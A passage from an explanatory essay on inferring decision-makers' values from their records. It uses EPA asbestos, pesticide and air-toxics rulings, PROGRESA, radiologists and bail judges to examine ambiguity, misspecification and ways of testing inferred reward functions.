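$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \ \text{ implies } \ g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

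The same ambiguity can therefore be harmless for one use and fatal for another:

| What stays undetermined | Auditing a trade-off | Predicting decisions under the same conditions | Acting under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and origin | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Can hide whether the agency cares about outcomes or actions | Harmless | Can change the best action |
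| Values of the separate results of an action | Can hide how bad the agency considers an accident | Harmless | Can change the best action |
| Features that never varied | Leaves their value unknown | Harmless | Dangerous if the features start to vary |

Auditors can answer some questions from past decisions but not others. The estimate of $49 million per cancer case from the asbestos rulings is a ratio between two measured features of one-off decisions, so it doesn't depend on the reward function's scale or zero point. But a legislator couldn't tell from the rulings whether the EPA wanted to prevent cancers or merely to be seen banning asbestos.

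A forecaster who expects conditions to stay the same can use any function in the feasible set of an inconsistent expert, because all the functions in that set predict the same frequencies. If the expert makes no errors, the forecaster should at least exclude functions that make several actions equally good, as the zero function does.

New conditions are the hardest case, but they don't always require knowing the true reward function. Rolland and colleagues show that two experts' records are enough for a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would add nothing to what the analyst already knows about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the traveller off course. No number of experts could identify the reward, because nobody controls the wind. Yet every reward function that fitted the behaviour of four experts, each with a different wind pattern, also gave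 the best policy under any other pattern. In the investment model, observing two firms was enough to predict a third firm's behaviour when productivity was far more volatile, although the reward was still ambiguous.

These conditions give only a yes-or-no answer. Lazzati and Metelli propose measuring how large a loss the ambiguity could cause. For a system that acts in new circumstances, the loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the system follows, calculated for each function in the feasible set. An analyst can then look for the choice whose largest loss across the set is smallest.

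Suppose the new plant design had raised the probability of an accident to 0.18 instead of 0.3. An approval would then be worth −0.16 under the function that values outcomes and still 0.8 under the function that values approval itself. The two functions imply different decisions, but wrongly approving a plant would lose only 0.16. That is reassuring only if the analyst has reason to think the agency doesn't consider an accident much worse than −10. A function with a good result worth 12 and an accident worth −100 fits the original approvals equally well, and under that function the same mistake would lose 8.16.

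## Telling values apart from beliefs, errors and pressure

In all these examples, the analyst knew how the decision-maker turned values into decisions. In practice, nobody knows this for certain. An official may disbelieve the risk estimates in the file, a doctor may misread an X-ray, or a lobby may sway the decision. If the choice model leaves out such influences, the analyst will mistake their effects for values. A difference between the assumed choice model and how the decisions were really made is called *misspecification*, and collecting more decisions doesn't correct it.

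### A cancer case worth $35 million or $60,000

The EPA's pesticide decisions show how hard it can be to interpret an implied value. US law requires the agency to weigh a pesticide's risks to people and the environment against its economic benefits, separately for each crop. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) collected the EPA's decisions between 1975 and 1989 on food-crop pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA cancelled 96 of the 245 uses, where a use is one pesticide on one crop.

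They fitted a probit model, as Van Houtven and Cropper later did for asbestos, with separate cancer risks for workers who apply the pesticide, workers who mix it, and consumers who eat its residues. Higher risks to applicators made cancellation more likely, and higher benefits to farmers made it less likely. The implied value of preventing a cancer case was about $35 million (in 1986 dollars) for an applicator and $60,000 for a consumer, a ratio of almost 600 to one.

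These figures rest on much less evidence than 245 separate decisions would provide. The uses involve only 19 chemicals, and for 14 of them the EPA made the same decision on every crop. For example, it cancelled all 18 uses of the fumigant EDB and none of the 26 uses of the fungicide benomyl. If officials made one decision per chemical in such cases, the estimates are less precise than they appear, as with the six kinds of asbestos brake part. Even if officials decided every use separately, the standard error of the $35 million estimate is $19.5 million.

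Another fungicide, captan, accounts for 44 of the 96 cancellations. For all 44, the EPA had estimated that captan's benefits were negligible. A ban that costs almost nothing makes sense at almost any value per cancer case, so nearly half of the cancellations put no useful lower bound on the implied value.

The coding also hides differences between decisions. The EPA let 52% of the uses continue with restrictions, such as requiring applicators to wear protective clothing, and only 5% without any. Cropper and colleagues had to count both as continuations because the EPA's documents seldom gave enough data to analyse each restriction. Where a cheap restriction removed most of the risk, the EPA could allow a pesticide and still place a high value on applicators' health.

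### An assumption about how many people were exposed

For asbestos, the EPA estimated the total number of cancers that each ban would prevent. For pesticides it usually gave only the risk to an individual, so the analysts had to supply the number of people exposed. Van Houtven and Cropper set out the conversion in an appendix to their 1996 reanalysis. If $a$ is the probit coefficient on the number of cancers per million people exposed over $T$ years, $b$ is the coefficient on the annual cost of a ban in millions of dollars, and $N$ is the number of people exposed, the implied value in millions is

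$$v = \frac{a \times 10^6 \times T/N}{-b}.$$

For applicators they had $a = 0.00056$ and $b = -0.043$, and they assumed a working life of 35 years and 10,000 applicators for every use. That gives

$$v = \frac{0.00056 \times 10^6 \times 35/10{,}000}{0.043} \approx 45.6,$$

or $45.6 million per case. With 5,000 applicators, the same decisions imply $91 million. The 1992 paper puts the number of applicators for a given crop at anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand, so even 5,000 may be too high. With 2,000 the implied value would be $228 million.

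The estimate of $45.6 million becomes $51.5 million in 1989 dollars, which Van Houtven and Cropper call "remarkably close" to their asbestos figure of $49 million. But the match depends on the figure of 10,000, which the pesticide decisions give no evidence for or against, so it does not show that the EPA applied one value per cancer case across the two programmes.

### Why consumers seem to count for so little

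Cropper and colleagues suggest that the EPA may have been especially concerned about people at high individual risk. The median applicator had a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 from a given use, compared with 2.3 in 100 million for the median consumer. (The 1996 paper gives the applicators' median as 1 in 1,000 and doesn't explain the difference.) Cropper and colleagues add that regulators often care more about the risk to the most exposed people than about the expected number of deaths.

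The coefficients are consistent with this. In the model that produced the $35 million, an extra lifetime risk of one in a million raised the score for cancellation by 0.012 if consumers bore it and by 0.00067 if applicators did. The EPA therefore responded about 18 times as strongly to the same individual risk when consumers bore it. The implied value of a consumer's cancer case, $60,000, is low only because the analysts multiplied each consumer's risk by a population of 210 million. If officials compared individual risks and never did that multiplication, they never weighed a consumer's cancer case against $60,000.

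Concern for individuals could also take the form of a fixed limit on risk. Van Houtven and Cropper tested a model in which the EPA cancels any use that exposes an individual to more than a certain risk, whatever the cost, and weighs costs against benefits below that level. This model did not fit significantly better than one in which the EPA always weighs costs against benefits, but the test statistic was 7.80, just short of the 7.82 needed for significance at the 5% level.

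Applicators are also easier to identify, because there are few of them and a doctor can more easily trace a cancer to years of spraying than to residues on fruit. Cropper and colleagues compare them to a baby in a well, whom people will pay more readily to rescue than to prevent an anonymous death. A regulator may also expect more blame for a death that someone can trace to its decision, in which case the $35 million partly reflects its wish to avoid blame.

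Officials may not have believed the estimates of cancer among consumers. The EPA's method assumed that farmers treated every acre of the crop and that residues stayed at the legal maximum until someone ate the food. It therefore estimated that benomyl caused about 200 cancers a year through almonds and another 200 through macadamia nuts, although most of the residue disappears before anyone eats the nuts. At $35 million a case, the harm from benomyl on almonds alone would be $7 billion a year. Even at $5 million a case it would be $1 billion, while the largest loss to farmers from any ban in the record was $227 million. The EPA still allowed benomyl on both crops, which is hard to explain if officials took the estimates literally and cared about consumers at all.

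An analyst cannot tell from the decisions alone how far this disbelief went. If officials thought the true dietary risk was a fraction $r$ of the published figure, the decisions establish only that $r$ times the value of a consumer's case is $60,000. If $r$ were 1%, the value of a case would be $6 million. Disbelief would explain the whole gap between consumers and applicators only if officials thought the published figures were nearly 600 times too high. The analyst would need evidence about officials' beliefs, such as internal memos, or a set of uses with measured residues. If the EPA reacted much more strongly to measured residues than to assumed ones, that would suggest disbelief.

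These studies use the agency's own estimates, which is right when officials relied on them. The almond case shows that officials can publish an estimate without relying on it.

### Pressure, missing numbers and second thoughts

*Pesticide Regulation and the Rule-making Process* (Cropper, Evans, Berardi and colleagues, 1992) estimated how public comments on the EPA's proposed decisions were related to its final decisions. For a pesticide use with an even chance of cancellation, the estimated chance was above 99% if an environmental group commented and about 3% if a growers' organisation did. Based on the coefficient on farmers' benefits, the environmental group's comment had the same effect as reducing those benefits by $48 million a year, and the growers' comment had the same effect as increasing them by $27 million a year. Academics also tended to comment against cancellation.

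Part of the apparent effect of comments probably reflects facts that the EPA was supposed to weigh, rather than pressure. Environmental groups commented more often on pesticides that endangered marine life, and growers commented more often when they had more to lose. The record of comments also leaves out the lobbying that some groups did before the agency proposed anything. When Anne Burford, whom many considered unsympathetic to environmentalists, ran the EPA, no environmental group commented, perhaps because they thought it futile.

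Including the comments raised the implied value for applicators from $32 million to $39 million, a change well within the margin of error. This makes sense if pressure shifted decisions up or down without changing how officials traded money against cancers. If growers had commented mainly on the uses that were most dangerous to applicators, leaving the comments out would have made the EPA look indifferent to applicators' cancers.

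Missing data created a different problem. The EPA had no estimate of the applicators' risk for 47% of the uses and no dollar estimate of farmers' benefits for 32%. When officials knew only that a ban would reduce yields, they were as reluctant to impose it as if it would cost farmers $37 million a year, about four times the average loss where they had an estimate. They may have thought the unmeasured losses were large, or felt that the agency shouldn't ban what it couldn't justify with numbers. The estimates also depend on how the analyst treats the gaps. In a slightly different model without indicators for missing risk data, the implied value of a consumer's case falls from $60,000 to $21,000, while the figure for applicators stays at $35 million.

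The agency also reversed 45 of its 116 proposals to cancel a use. Cropper, Evans, Berardi and colleagues estimated that the proposals implied values of $72 million for an applicator's case and $9 million for a consumer's, while the final decisions implied $35 million and $21,000. Half of the dietary risk estimates had changed in the meantime, but new information explained little of the shift. The proposals' weights, applied to the updated data, correctly predicted only 63% of the final decisions. Adding the comments raised this to 79%, and letting the weights change raised it to 93%.

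The EPA's record contains two sets of implied values, and the value of a consumer's case is more than 400 times as high in one as in the other. An analyst who wants the agency's own judgement might prefer the proposals, since growers hadn't yet formally objected. But the higher estimates depend on counting DBCP and EDB as proposed for complete cancellation, on the grounds that the EPA ordered emergency suspensions of both soon afterwards. In the proposals as issued, the risk to applicators had no significant effect. The classification of two chemicals out of 19 can therefore determine whether the agency seems to have cared about applicators when it drafted its proposals.

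### Who benefits and who is valued

In the pesticide record, analysts had the agency's own estimates of what each ban would achieve, but many public programmes rank people without estimating what each will gain. If a programme puts one group first, officials may care more about that group, or the group may benefit more. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) separate these explanations by measuring the benefits independently.

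One study examined PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families a cash grant. The programme ranked households within poor villages by a poverty score. The government introduced it in stages, in random order. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and 186 in 2000. Until they joined, the later villages showed what would have happened without the grant.

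The first step estimates how much each type of household gained. On average, the grant raised consumption by about 16%, slightly reduced young children's sick days, and had almost no effect on school attendance. Indigenous households gained much more in consumption than others. The main estimates come from ordinary regression. A causal forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, gave similar results.

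The second step looks for the values that best explain the ranking, given those gains. It scores the treatment of household $i$ as

$$S_i = \omega(x_i)\Big(\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j\, \Delta v_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the household's predicted gain in outcome $j$, such as consumption or health, and $\beta_j$ is the weight on that outcome. The constant $\alpha$ is the value of giving the grant regardless of its effects, which the researchers set to 1. The *welfare weight* $\omega(x_i)$ measures how much a household with characteristics $x_i$ counts. The model treats the ranking as a series of choices, with the top household chosen from all the households, the second from the rest, and so on. McFadden's logit formula gives the probability of each choice.

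If we ignore the gains, indigenous households seem strongly favoured, with a score 1.83 times that of otherwise similar households. Once the gains are included, their welfare weight is only 0.84 times that of other households, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. Both results can hold if indigenous households gain more from the grant. The estimated weight on the logarithm of consumption is 6.07. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the grant raised that logarithm by 0.30 for an indigenous household and by 0.05 for another. The terms in brackets would then be about 2.82 and 1.30, so with equal welfare weights the first household would score about 2.16 times as high as the second. Since the actual ratio is 1.83, the implied relative weight would be $1.83/2.16$, or about 0.85.

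There is fairly strong evidence that indigenous households ranked high largely because they gained more, but weaker evidence that the programme valued them less. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the weight on indigenous households became positive, but much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The weight also became slightly positive when they used only eligibility and ignored the order of the ranking. When they left consumption out altogether, most of the apparent favouritism returned.

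Björkegren and colleagues also have to assume that some characteristics change a household's gains but not its welfare weight, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*. The number of women aged 20 to 34, for instance, helps predict how much a household benefits, but officials probably didn't value a family more or less because of it. Without this restriction, the analyst could explain the whole ranking by weights alone and set every $\beta_j$ to zero. If officials favoured needy families and the excluded characteristics were signs of need, the analyst could mistake that preference for an interest in raising consumption.

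### What the officials could have known

The officials who designed the PROGRESA score didn't have these measured gains. They classified households as poor or not by income per person, then built a score that predicted the classification from characteristics such as housing and occupation. They couldn't have decided to give indigenous households 16% less weight, because they didn't yet know how much more those households would gain. Björkegren and colleagues accept that if the officials held different beliefs about the benefits, their values may have differed from the ones the method infers.

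Unlike the asbestos estimate, the PROGRESA weights don't describe a trade that officials meant to make. They show the values under which the programme's actual results make sense, which may be more useful to a legislator deciding whether to keep it. But it would be unfair to accuse the officials of bias based on these weights, and a system that learned the weight of 0.84 as though someone had chosen it would be copying an unintended result.

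In 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 residents of Mexico about how such a programme should treat different households. The median answers gave indigenous households about 7% more weight than others. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) presents this as a mismatch of the kind an audit can reveal and a government can correct. The government had already revised the score in 2003, and the new version implied about 6% more weight for indigenous households. However, a 2023 survey can't show what Mexicans wanted in 1997.

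The weight on consumption is harder to interpret because families choose how to spend their money. A family that spends its grant as it thinks best has no reason to prefer slightly more consumption to slightly more of anything else it could have bought. An official who shared the family's values would therefore care how much the grant eased its budget, but not what it bought. The positive weight on consumption implies that the programme valued consumption more than the families did. The researchers call this paternalism, and their test strongly rejects the alternative. The residents surveyed also supported some paternalism, but they cared more about children's health than the ranking implied.

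### Experts who differ in skill

Misreading the evidence can also look like a difference in values. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied radiologists in the US veterans' health system who checked chest X-rays for pneumonia. Some diagnosed it far more often than others, even when they saw similar patients. The usual interpretation would be that the radiologists who diagnosed it more often were more worried about missing a case.

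Suppose two radiologists each see 100 patients, ten of whom have pneumonia, and both consider a miss five times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula for inverse decision theory, both should diagnose anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above one in six. The more skilled radiologist can narrow the suspicious X-rays down to 12, which include all ten cases, and diagnoses all 12 patients. The less skilled one can only narrow the X-rays down to 30, which include nine of the cases. As far as this radiologist can tell, each of those patients has a 30% chance of pneumonia, so he or she diagnoses all 30 and misses one case. An analyst who assumed equal skill would conclude that the second radiologist considered misses worse than the first did.

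Missed cases can show whether radiologists differ in skill. If two radiologists are equally skilled, the one who diagnoses more patients should miss fewer cases. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found instead that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. In their model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. They also estimate that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, so less skilled radiologists sensibly diagnose more patients. The comparison works because chance largely determined which radiologist saw which patient. The EPA's archive doesn't allow this comparison because only one agency reviewed each pesticide.

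### Outcomes that nobody sees

A radiologist's missed diagnosis is discovered when the patient returns with pneumonia, but a false alarm may never be discovered because the patient has already been treated. Similarly, an analyst can see whether a defendant released before trial returns to court, but not whether a detained defendant would have returned.

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Ashesh Rambachan (2024) uses more lenient judges' decisions to limit what the missing outcomes could be. Suppose that a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 older defendants, and seven of them miss their court dates. Other judges, who are assigned similar defendants by chance, release 95 of every 100, and eight miss their court dates. If all 100 were released, between eight and 13 would miss court, depending on how many of the five whom the lenient judges detained would have done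 so. So between one and six of the 30 defendants the strict judge detained (3% to 20%) would have missed court. Without the lenient judges, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

The analyst can now test whether the strict judge's decisions fit any consistent values. If they do, the judge releases defendants whose risk is below some threshold and detains the rest. Suppose the older defendants the judge detained had a risk of at most 20%, while 30% of the younger defendants the judge released missed their court dates. Then the threshold is at most 20% for older defendants and at least 30% for younger ones. Either the judge minds more when an older defendant misses court, or the judge misjudges the risks.

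Decisions alone can't show whether a judge has different values or is making prediction mistakes. To separate the two, Rambachan has to assume that some characteristics affect the risk of misconduct but not how much the judge minds it, the same kind of exclusion restriction as in the PROGRESA study. On that assumption, he estimates that at least 20% of the New York City judges he studied made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. If a judge had a reason to treat younger defendants more leniently, the test would count that value as a mistake.

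### Can behaviour alone show what is a mistake?

Every study so far has relied on an assumption that separates values from mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that any analysis of behaviour needs such an assumption. They describe a decision-maker by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the decision-maker's biases and errors. The analyst sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and wants to recover both $R$ and $p$.

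Many pairs of values and decision procedures produce the same policy. Suppose the EPA bans dangerous pesticides that bring farmers little benefit. It might want to prevent cancer at a reasonable cost and choose sensibly, want to cause cancer at great expense and always pick the worst option by its own standards, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict every ruling correctly.

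Unlike the ambiguities in the previous section, this one doesn't shrink when the analyst observes the agency in new conditions. An agency with reversed goals that always chooses the worst option behaves exactly like a sensible agency in any conditions, so riskier pesticides or a different discount factor wouldn't help. The familiar remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, with only a short addition that runs one on the other. And given a program for the policy, a short addition turns it into the explanation that the agency wants nothing and follows a routine. So

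$$K(\text{routine, no goal}) \leq K(\pi) + c_1 \leq K(p,R) + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that don't depend on the agency. The absurd explanation is never much more complicated than the true one. It may well be simpler, because a true account of human values and biases would contain a great deal of detail that the behaviour itself doesn't require.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake and cannot come from behaviour. We already have many of these. We can reject the idea that the EPA is trying to cause cancer, for example, because the law gives it the opposite task, its staff explain their reasoning, and people generally do better than the worst available option. These reasons rule out the absurd explanations, but they do so with evidence other than the decisions,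 as Armstrong and Mindermann argue is necessary.

General knowledge about people helps less when the competing explanations are all reasonable. An EPA that valued preventing a consumer's cancer at $60,000 and trusted its risk estimates would make the same decisions as one that valued it at $6 million and thought the estimates were 100 times too high. What we know about people in general rules out neither explanation. For regulatory records, this ambiguity between reasonable explanations is the more serious form of the problem.

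Another reply is to learn people's biases from tasks where their goals are already known. If someone plays a game for money, the analyst knows the reward and can study how the player falls short. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) tested this with simulated decision-makers. Learning the bias could give better estimates than assuming the wrong one, but it required replacing exact planning with an approximate neural version, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. The approach also assumes that people make the same mistakes when their goals are unknown, and it isn't obvious what task with a known goal could be used to study a regulator.

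### Reading an expert who ignores evidence

With a narrower idea of how the expert falls short, an analyst can sometimes recover the values exactly. Laidlaw and Russell consider a decision-maker who chooses the best rule available from a limited set. The set might contain only rules that ignore a certain test result. For example, a doctor might decide whether to treat for a heart attack by how severe the pain is, without looking at a blood test. Suppose these are the true chances of a heart attack:

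| | Positive test | Negative test | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | 62% | 2% | 20% |
| Mild pain | 29% | 1% | 8% |

The doctor treats everyone with severe pain and sends everyone else home. An analyst who assumes that the doctor uses the blood test will find these decisions inconsistent, because treating patients with a 2% chance of a heart attack implies a threshold of 2% or less, while sending home patients with a 29% chance implies a threshold above 29%. An analyst who knows that the doctor ignores the test will use the last column instead and put the threshold between 8% and 20%. The doctor therefore considers a miss between 4 and 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which is what the analyst would also conclude if a careful doctor had made the same decisions in a hospital without blood tests.

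Usually the analyst doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores. This makes the problem harder, because the analyst may have to work out both the threshold and which of several limited sets of rules the doctor uses. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the threshold can still be found if these sets satisfy a smoothness condition. As with careful doctors, the decisions must also involve enough uncertainty.

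An analyst who recovers the threshold can improve on the doctor by applying it to all the evidence, so that patients with mild pain and a positive test get treatment. This is a large advantage over copying the doctor's decisions. But the theory covers only doctors who make the best decisions they can with the evidence they use. If a doctor with a threshold of 20% estimated every risk at twice its true value, the analyst would infer a threshold of 10% and overestimate how much the doctor feared misses.

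### How much a slightly wrong choice model matters

No choice model is exactly right, and Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly right model often doesn't give nearly right values. They show that, for the standard choice models, even a very small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function.

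Potential shaping shows why the inference is so sensitive to the discount factor. The added rewards cancel out over time only if the decision-maker uses the discount factor for which they were calculated. If the true discount factor is 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.89, one hundredth of the next state's potential is left over each year. For a potential of $40 million, that is $400,000, but the leftover amount could be arbitrarily large because nothing in the record limits the size of the potential.

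Some errors are less harmful. In the maximum-entropy model, misjudging how consistent the expert is multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so an auditor estimating dollars per cancer case would get the same answer.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2023) give a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that a small bias in the choice model can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they also prove that the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the choice model under certain conditions, which roughly require that any change in the reward would noticeably change the behaviour. Under these conditions, improving the choice model lowers the maximum possible error in the reward.

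How closely a record meets such conditions depends on the cases in it. Suppose a clerk at a drug agency enters the wrong decision in 1% of cases, and the analyst's model doesn't allow for this. If approving a certain poison would be 20 units worse than refusing it, the agency would practically never approve it, but the record would show approvals 1% of the time. Under the logit model, the analyst would infer that approval was only $\ln 99$, or 4.6 units, worse, and would infer the same if it were actually 2,000 units worse. For a borderline drug that the agency approves 60% of the time, the clerk's errors would change the recorded rate to 59.8%, and the inferred difference in value would be wrong by only 2%.

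## Testing an inferred function

Since no choice model is exactly right, an analyst has to test whether the inferred function is good enough for its purpose. Nobody can look up the true values behind a real record, so each test checks something easier to observe, and a function can pass several tests and fail the next. It makes sense to run the tests that need only a computer first and those that take up experts' time last.

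### Simulated agencies

The analyst can invent a decision-maker with known values, generate its rulings on the real cases, and check whether the method recovers those values. Anyone can do a simple version by hand for the 31 asbestos products. An agency that never erred and valued preventing a cancer case at $49 million would have banned every product for which a ban cost up to $48.2 million per case prevented, and allowed every product for which it cost $61.8 million or more. Its rulings would place the value between those two figures. A value of $25 million would leave a range of $20.1 million to $39.5 million, and a value of $1 billion would leave a range of $500 million to $2.7 billion. The analyst could therefore infer a value near $49 million fairly precisely from the products the EPA reviewed, but not a much higher one.

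A fuller version adds errors as large as the probit model estimated. The analyst sets the value at $49 million, generates a thousand artificial records with these errors, and fits the model to each. The estimates should centre on $49 million, and about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals should contain it. The usual formula for these intervals assumes a large sample, so it may fail with only 31 rulings. The simulation would show whether it does.

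This test can't reveal a wrong choice model, because the artificial agency follows the model that the analyst assumed. It also helps to simulate agencies that break the assumptions, such as one that decides on all six brake products in a single discussion, or one whose errors grow with the stakes. If the estimate stays near $49 million, those assumptions matter less, though analysts can simulate only the failures they have thought of.

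### Decisions held back from the fit

The next test is to fit the function to part of the record of real decisions and predict the rest. Many researchers choose the held-back part at random, which is a poor test when cases are related. In the pesticide record, for example, the EPA usually treated a chemical the same way on every crop. A rule that copies what the EPA did with the same chemical on most other crops predicts about 85% of the 245 decisions correctly, without using any costs or cancer risks. Van Houtven and Cropper's probit models, which use both, get 86% or 87% right on the data used to fit them.

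With a random split, a flexible method could recognise each chemical by its toxicity figures and score well for the same reason. The copied radiotherapy plans also had this problem. A better test is to hold back every crop for one chemical, fit the function to the other 18, and repeat this for each chemical. The copying rule then has no other crops for the same chemical to copy from.

The held-out decisions should match the intended use. An analyst who wants to apply the function to another agency should hold back whole agencies, and one who wants to predict next year's decisions should hold back the latest years. The test also needs a trivial baseline. The EPA let 61% of the pesticide uses continue, so a function that predicts 61% of those decisions correctly is no more accurate than always predicting "continue".

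The baseline's accuracy can change over time. Always predicting "continue" would have been right for 69% of the uses decided up to 1985, but for only 44% of those decided from 1986 to 1989. The later period covers three chemicals, and captan accounts for 65 of its 79 uses, so a function's score on that period would mostly show how well it predicted the captan decisions.

Counting correct predictions also ignores how confident the model was. A better score is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual decision. If the EPA does not ban a product, a model that gave a ban a 60% chance scores $\ln 0.4 \approx -0.9$, while one that gave it a 99% chance scores $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$. Even so, no score on held-back decisions can distinguish two functions that predict the same decisions, and most held-back decisions come from cases much like those used to fit the model.

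### Prediction across a change of rules

A change in the law is a harder test. An analyst who has separated an agency's values from the rules it works under should be able to predict what the agency does after a rule changes, by changing the rule and keeping the values the same.

The EPA's decisions on toxic air pollutants allow such a test. Van Houtven and Cropper collected decisions the agency made between 1975 and 1990 on 40 types of facility, such as copper smelters and gasoline terminals, that emitted benzene, arsenic, radionuclides or vinyl chloride. For each type, the EPA had considered doing nothing and at least one level of control. It had estimated every option's annual cost, the cancer cases that would remain, and the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person, usually someone living close to the facility.

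The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to protect health with "an ample margin of safety" and did not let it consider costs. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in a vinyl chloride case that the EPA had been considering costs improperly. From then on, the EPA had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it could weigh costs.

Van Houtven and Cropper fitted McFadden's multinomial logit, giving option $i$ the score $aM_i + bC_i$, where $M_i$ is the number of cancer cases it prevents each year and $C_i$ is its annual cost in millions of dollars. For all 40 sources together, they estimated $a = 9.93$ and $b = -0.065$, which implies a value of about $153 million per case prevented. When they let the weight on cost change after the 1987 ruling, they estimated $a = 21.64$, with $b = -1.33$ before the ruling and $-0.11$ after it. These estimates imply a value of $16 million per case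 before the ruling and $194 million after it.

The third model follows the court's reasoning more closely. It lets the weight on cost change after 1987 only where the most exposed person's risk was above 1 in 10,000. The implied value is about $15 million before the ruling, and it stays there afterwards for sources below that risk. For sources above it, the weight on cost after the ruling is not significantly different from zero.

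| Model | Value per case before the ruling | Value per case after the ruling | Decisions predicted | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight on cost | $153 million | $153 million | 74% | −18.84 |
| Weight changes after 1987 | $16 million | $194 million | 82% | −14.54 |
| Weight changes after 1987 only above 1 in 10,000 | $15 million | $15 million at lower risks; costs ignored at higher ones | 91% | −11.77 |

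An auditor who stopped at the second model would report that the EPA had become twelve times as willing to spend money on preventing cancer. In the third model, that willingness doesn't change. The court had stopped the EPA from weighing costs in the most dangerous cases, and because the second model couldn't represent such a rule, the rule's effect appeared as a higher value per cancer case. A wrong functional form can therefore look like a change of values. The two models have the same number of coefficients, and the record is about 16 times as probable under the third.

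Van Houtven and Cropper also tested whether the shift had begun before the ruling or after 1987, and rejected both. But they fitted all three models to the whole record, so the percentages don't measure how well the models would predict new decisions. Always predicting "don't regulate" would have been right for 62% of the 34 sources they list.

Ten of the 34 decisions on their list came before the ruling, so a function fitted to those ten can be tested on the other 24. Any value between $14.3 million and $70 million per case explains all ten. An analyst in 1987 who applied a value from that range to the 24 later sources would have predicted 17 or 18 of them correctly. Predicting "never regulate" every time would have got 16 right, so a function that fitted the earlier decisions perfectly was almost useless for predicting the later ones.

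At $16 million per case, the forecast misses five sources that the EPA regulated at a cost of $33 million to $179 million per case. In all five, the most exposed person faced a risk above 1 in 10,000. The EPA regulated none of the 12 later sources at or below that level. An analyst who looked at the forecast's errors together, instead of just counting them, could have found the missing rule.

The third model still leaves some decisions unexplained. After 1987, the EPA left four sources with risks above 1 in 10,000 uncontrolled. Controls on one of them, Department of Energy facilities, would have cost $200,000 a year, or under $7 million per case. For underground uranium mines, the EPA chose an option that left the most exposed person with a risk of 3 in 10,000, although spending another $400,000 a year would have reduced it to 1 in 10,000. An agency that ignored costs at high risks would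 have required the extra spending in both cases.

Van Houtven and Cropper also report an implied value of $217 million for these high-risk sources, with an interval from $80 million to $353 million. That interval must be too narrow, because their test does not rule out a weight of zero on cost, and the implied value therefore has no upper limit.

### Comparison with what people say

Officials' statements are evidence from outside the record of decisions. In 1988 the EPA proposed several possible levels of acceptable individual risk for air pollutants. The highest was 1 in 10,000, the level used in the third model, though the agency never officially adopted it. The match supports the model because Van Houtven and Cropper did not have to search the decisions for the best-fitting cut-off.

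But the same record shows why an analyst shouldn't reject a function merely because it contradicts a stated policy. Before 1987, costs were legally not supposed to affect the EPA's decisions, but the decisions show that they did. Such a contradiction may mean that the function is wrong or that officials didn't follow the stated policy.

Specific questions are more useful than general ones. An analyst who has inferred that officials value preventing one case at $15 million could ask them whether they would require a control that prevents one case for $10 million, and then one that does so for $25 million. The officials should answer before they see the inferred value. If they would require both controls or neither, the analyst has reason to recheck the choice model.

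A survey of the public can show whether people share the inferred values, but not whether the researchers inferred them correctly. For example, the Mexican residents surveyed for the PROGRESA study had not designed the programme.

### Distances between reward functions

An analyst who has another function to compare with the inferred one, such as the true function in a simulation, can measure the distance between them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why the usual measure, the square root of the summed squared differences between the rewards, is misleading. Doubling every reward leaves all decisions unchanged but can create a large distance. Two functions with very small rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

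In the lakeside factory example, the water function and the permit function rank all policies the same way. A third function, the "cheap-lake function", is the water function with a murky year costing $1 million instead of $4 million. A regulator using it would leave the permit unchanged, which is the wrong decision under the water function and would lose about $3 million. Yet by the usual measure, the cheap-lake function is closer to the water function ($4.2 million away) than the permit function is ($12.3 million away).

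A better distance first removes the differences that don't affect decisions. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed one called EPIC in 2020. It replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$, where $s'$ is the state that follows, with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random. This cancels any potential shaping. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted functions, the distance is

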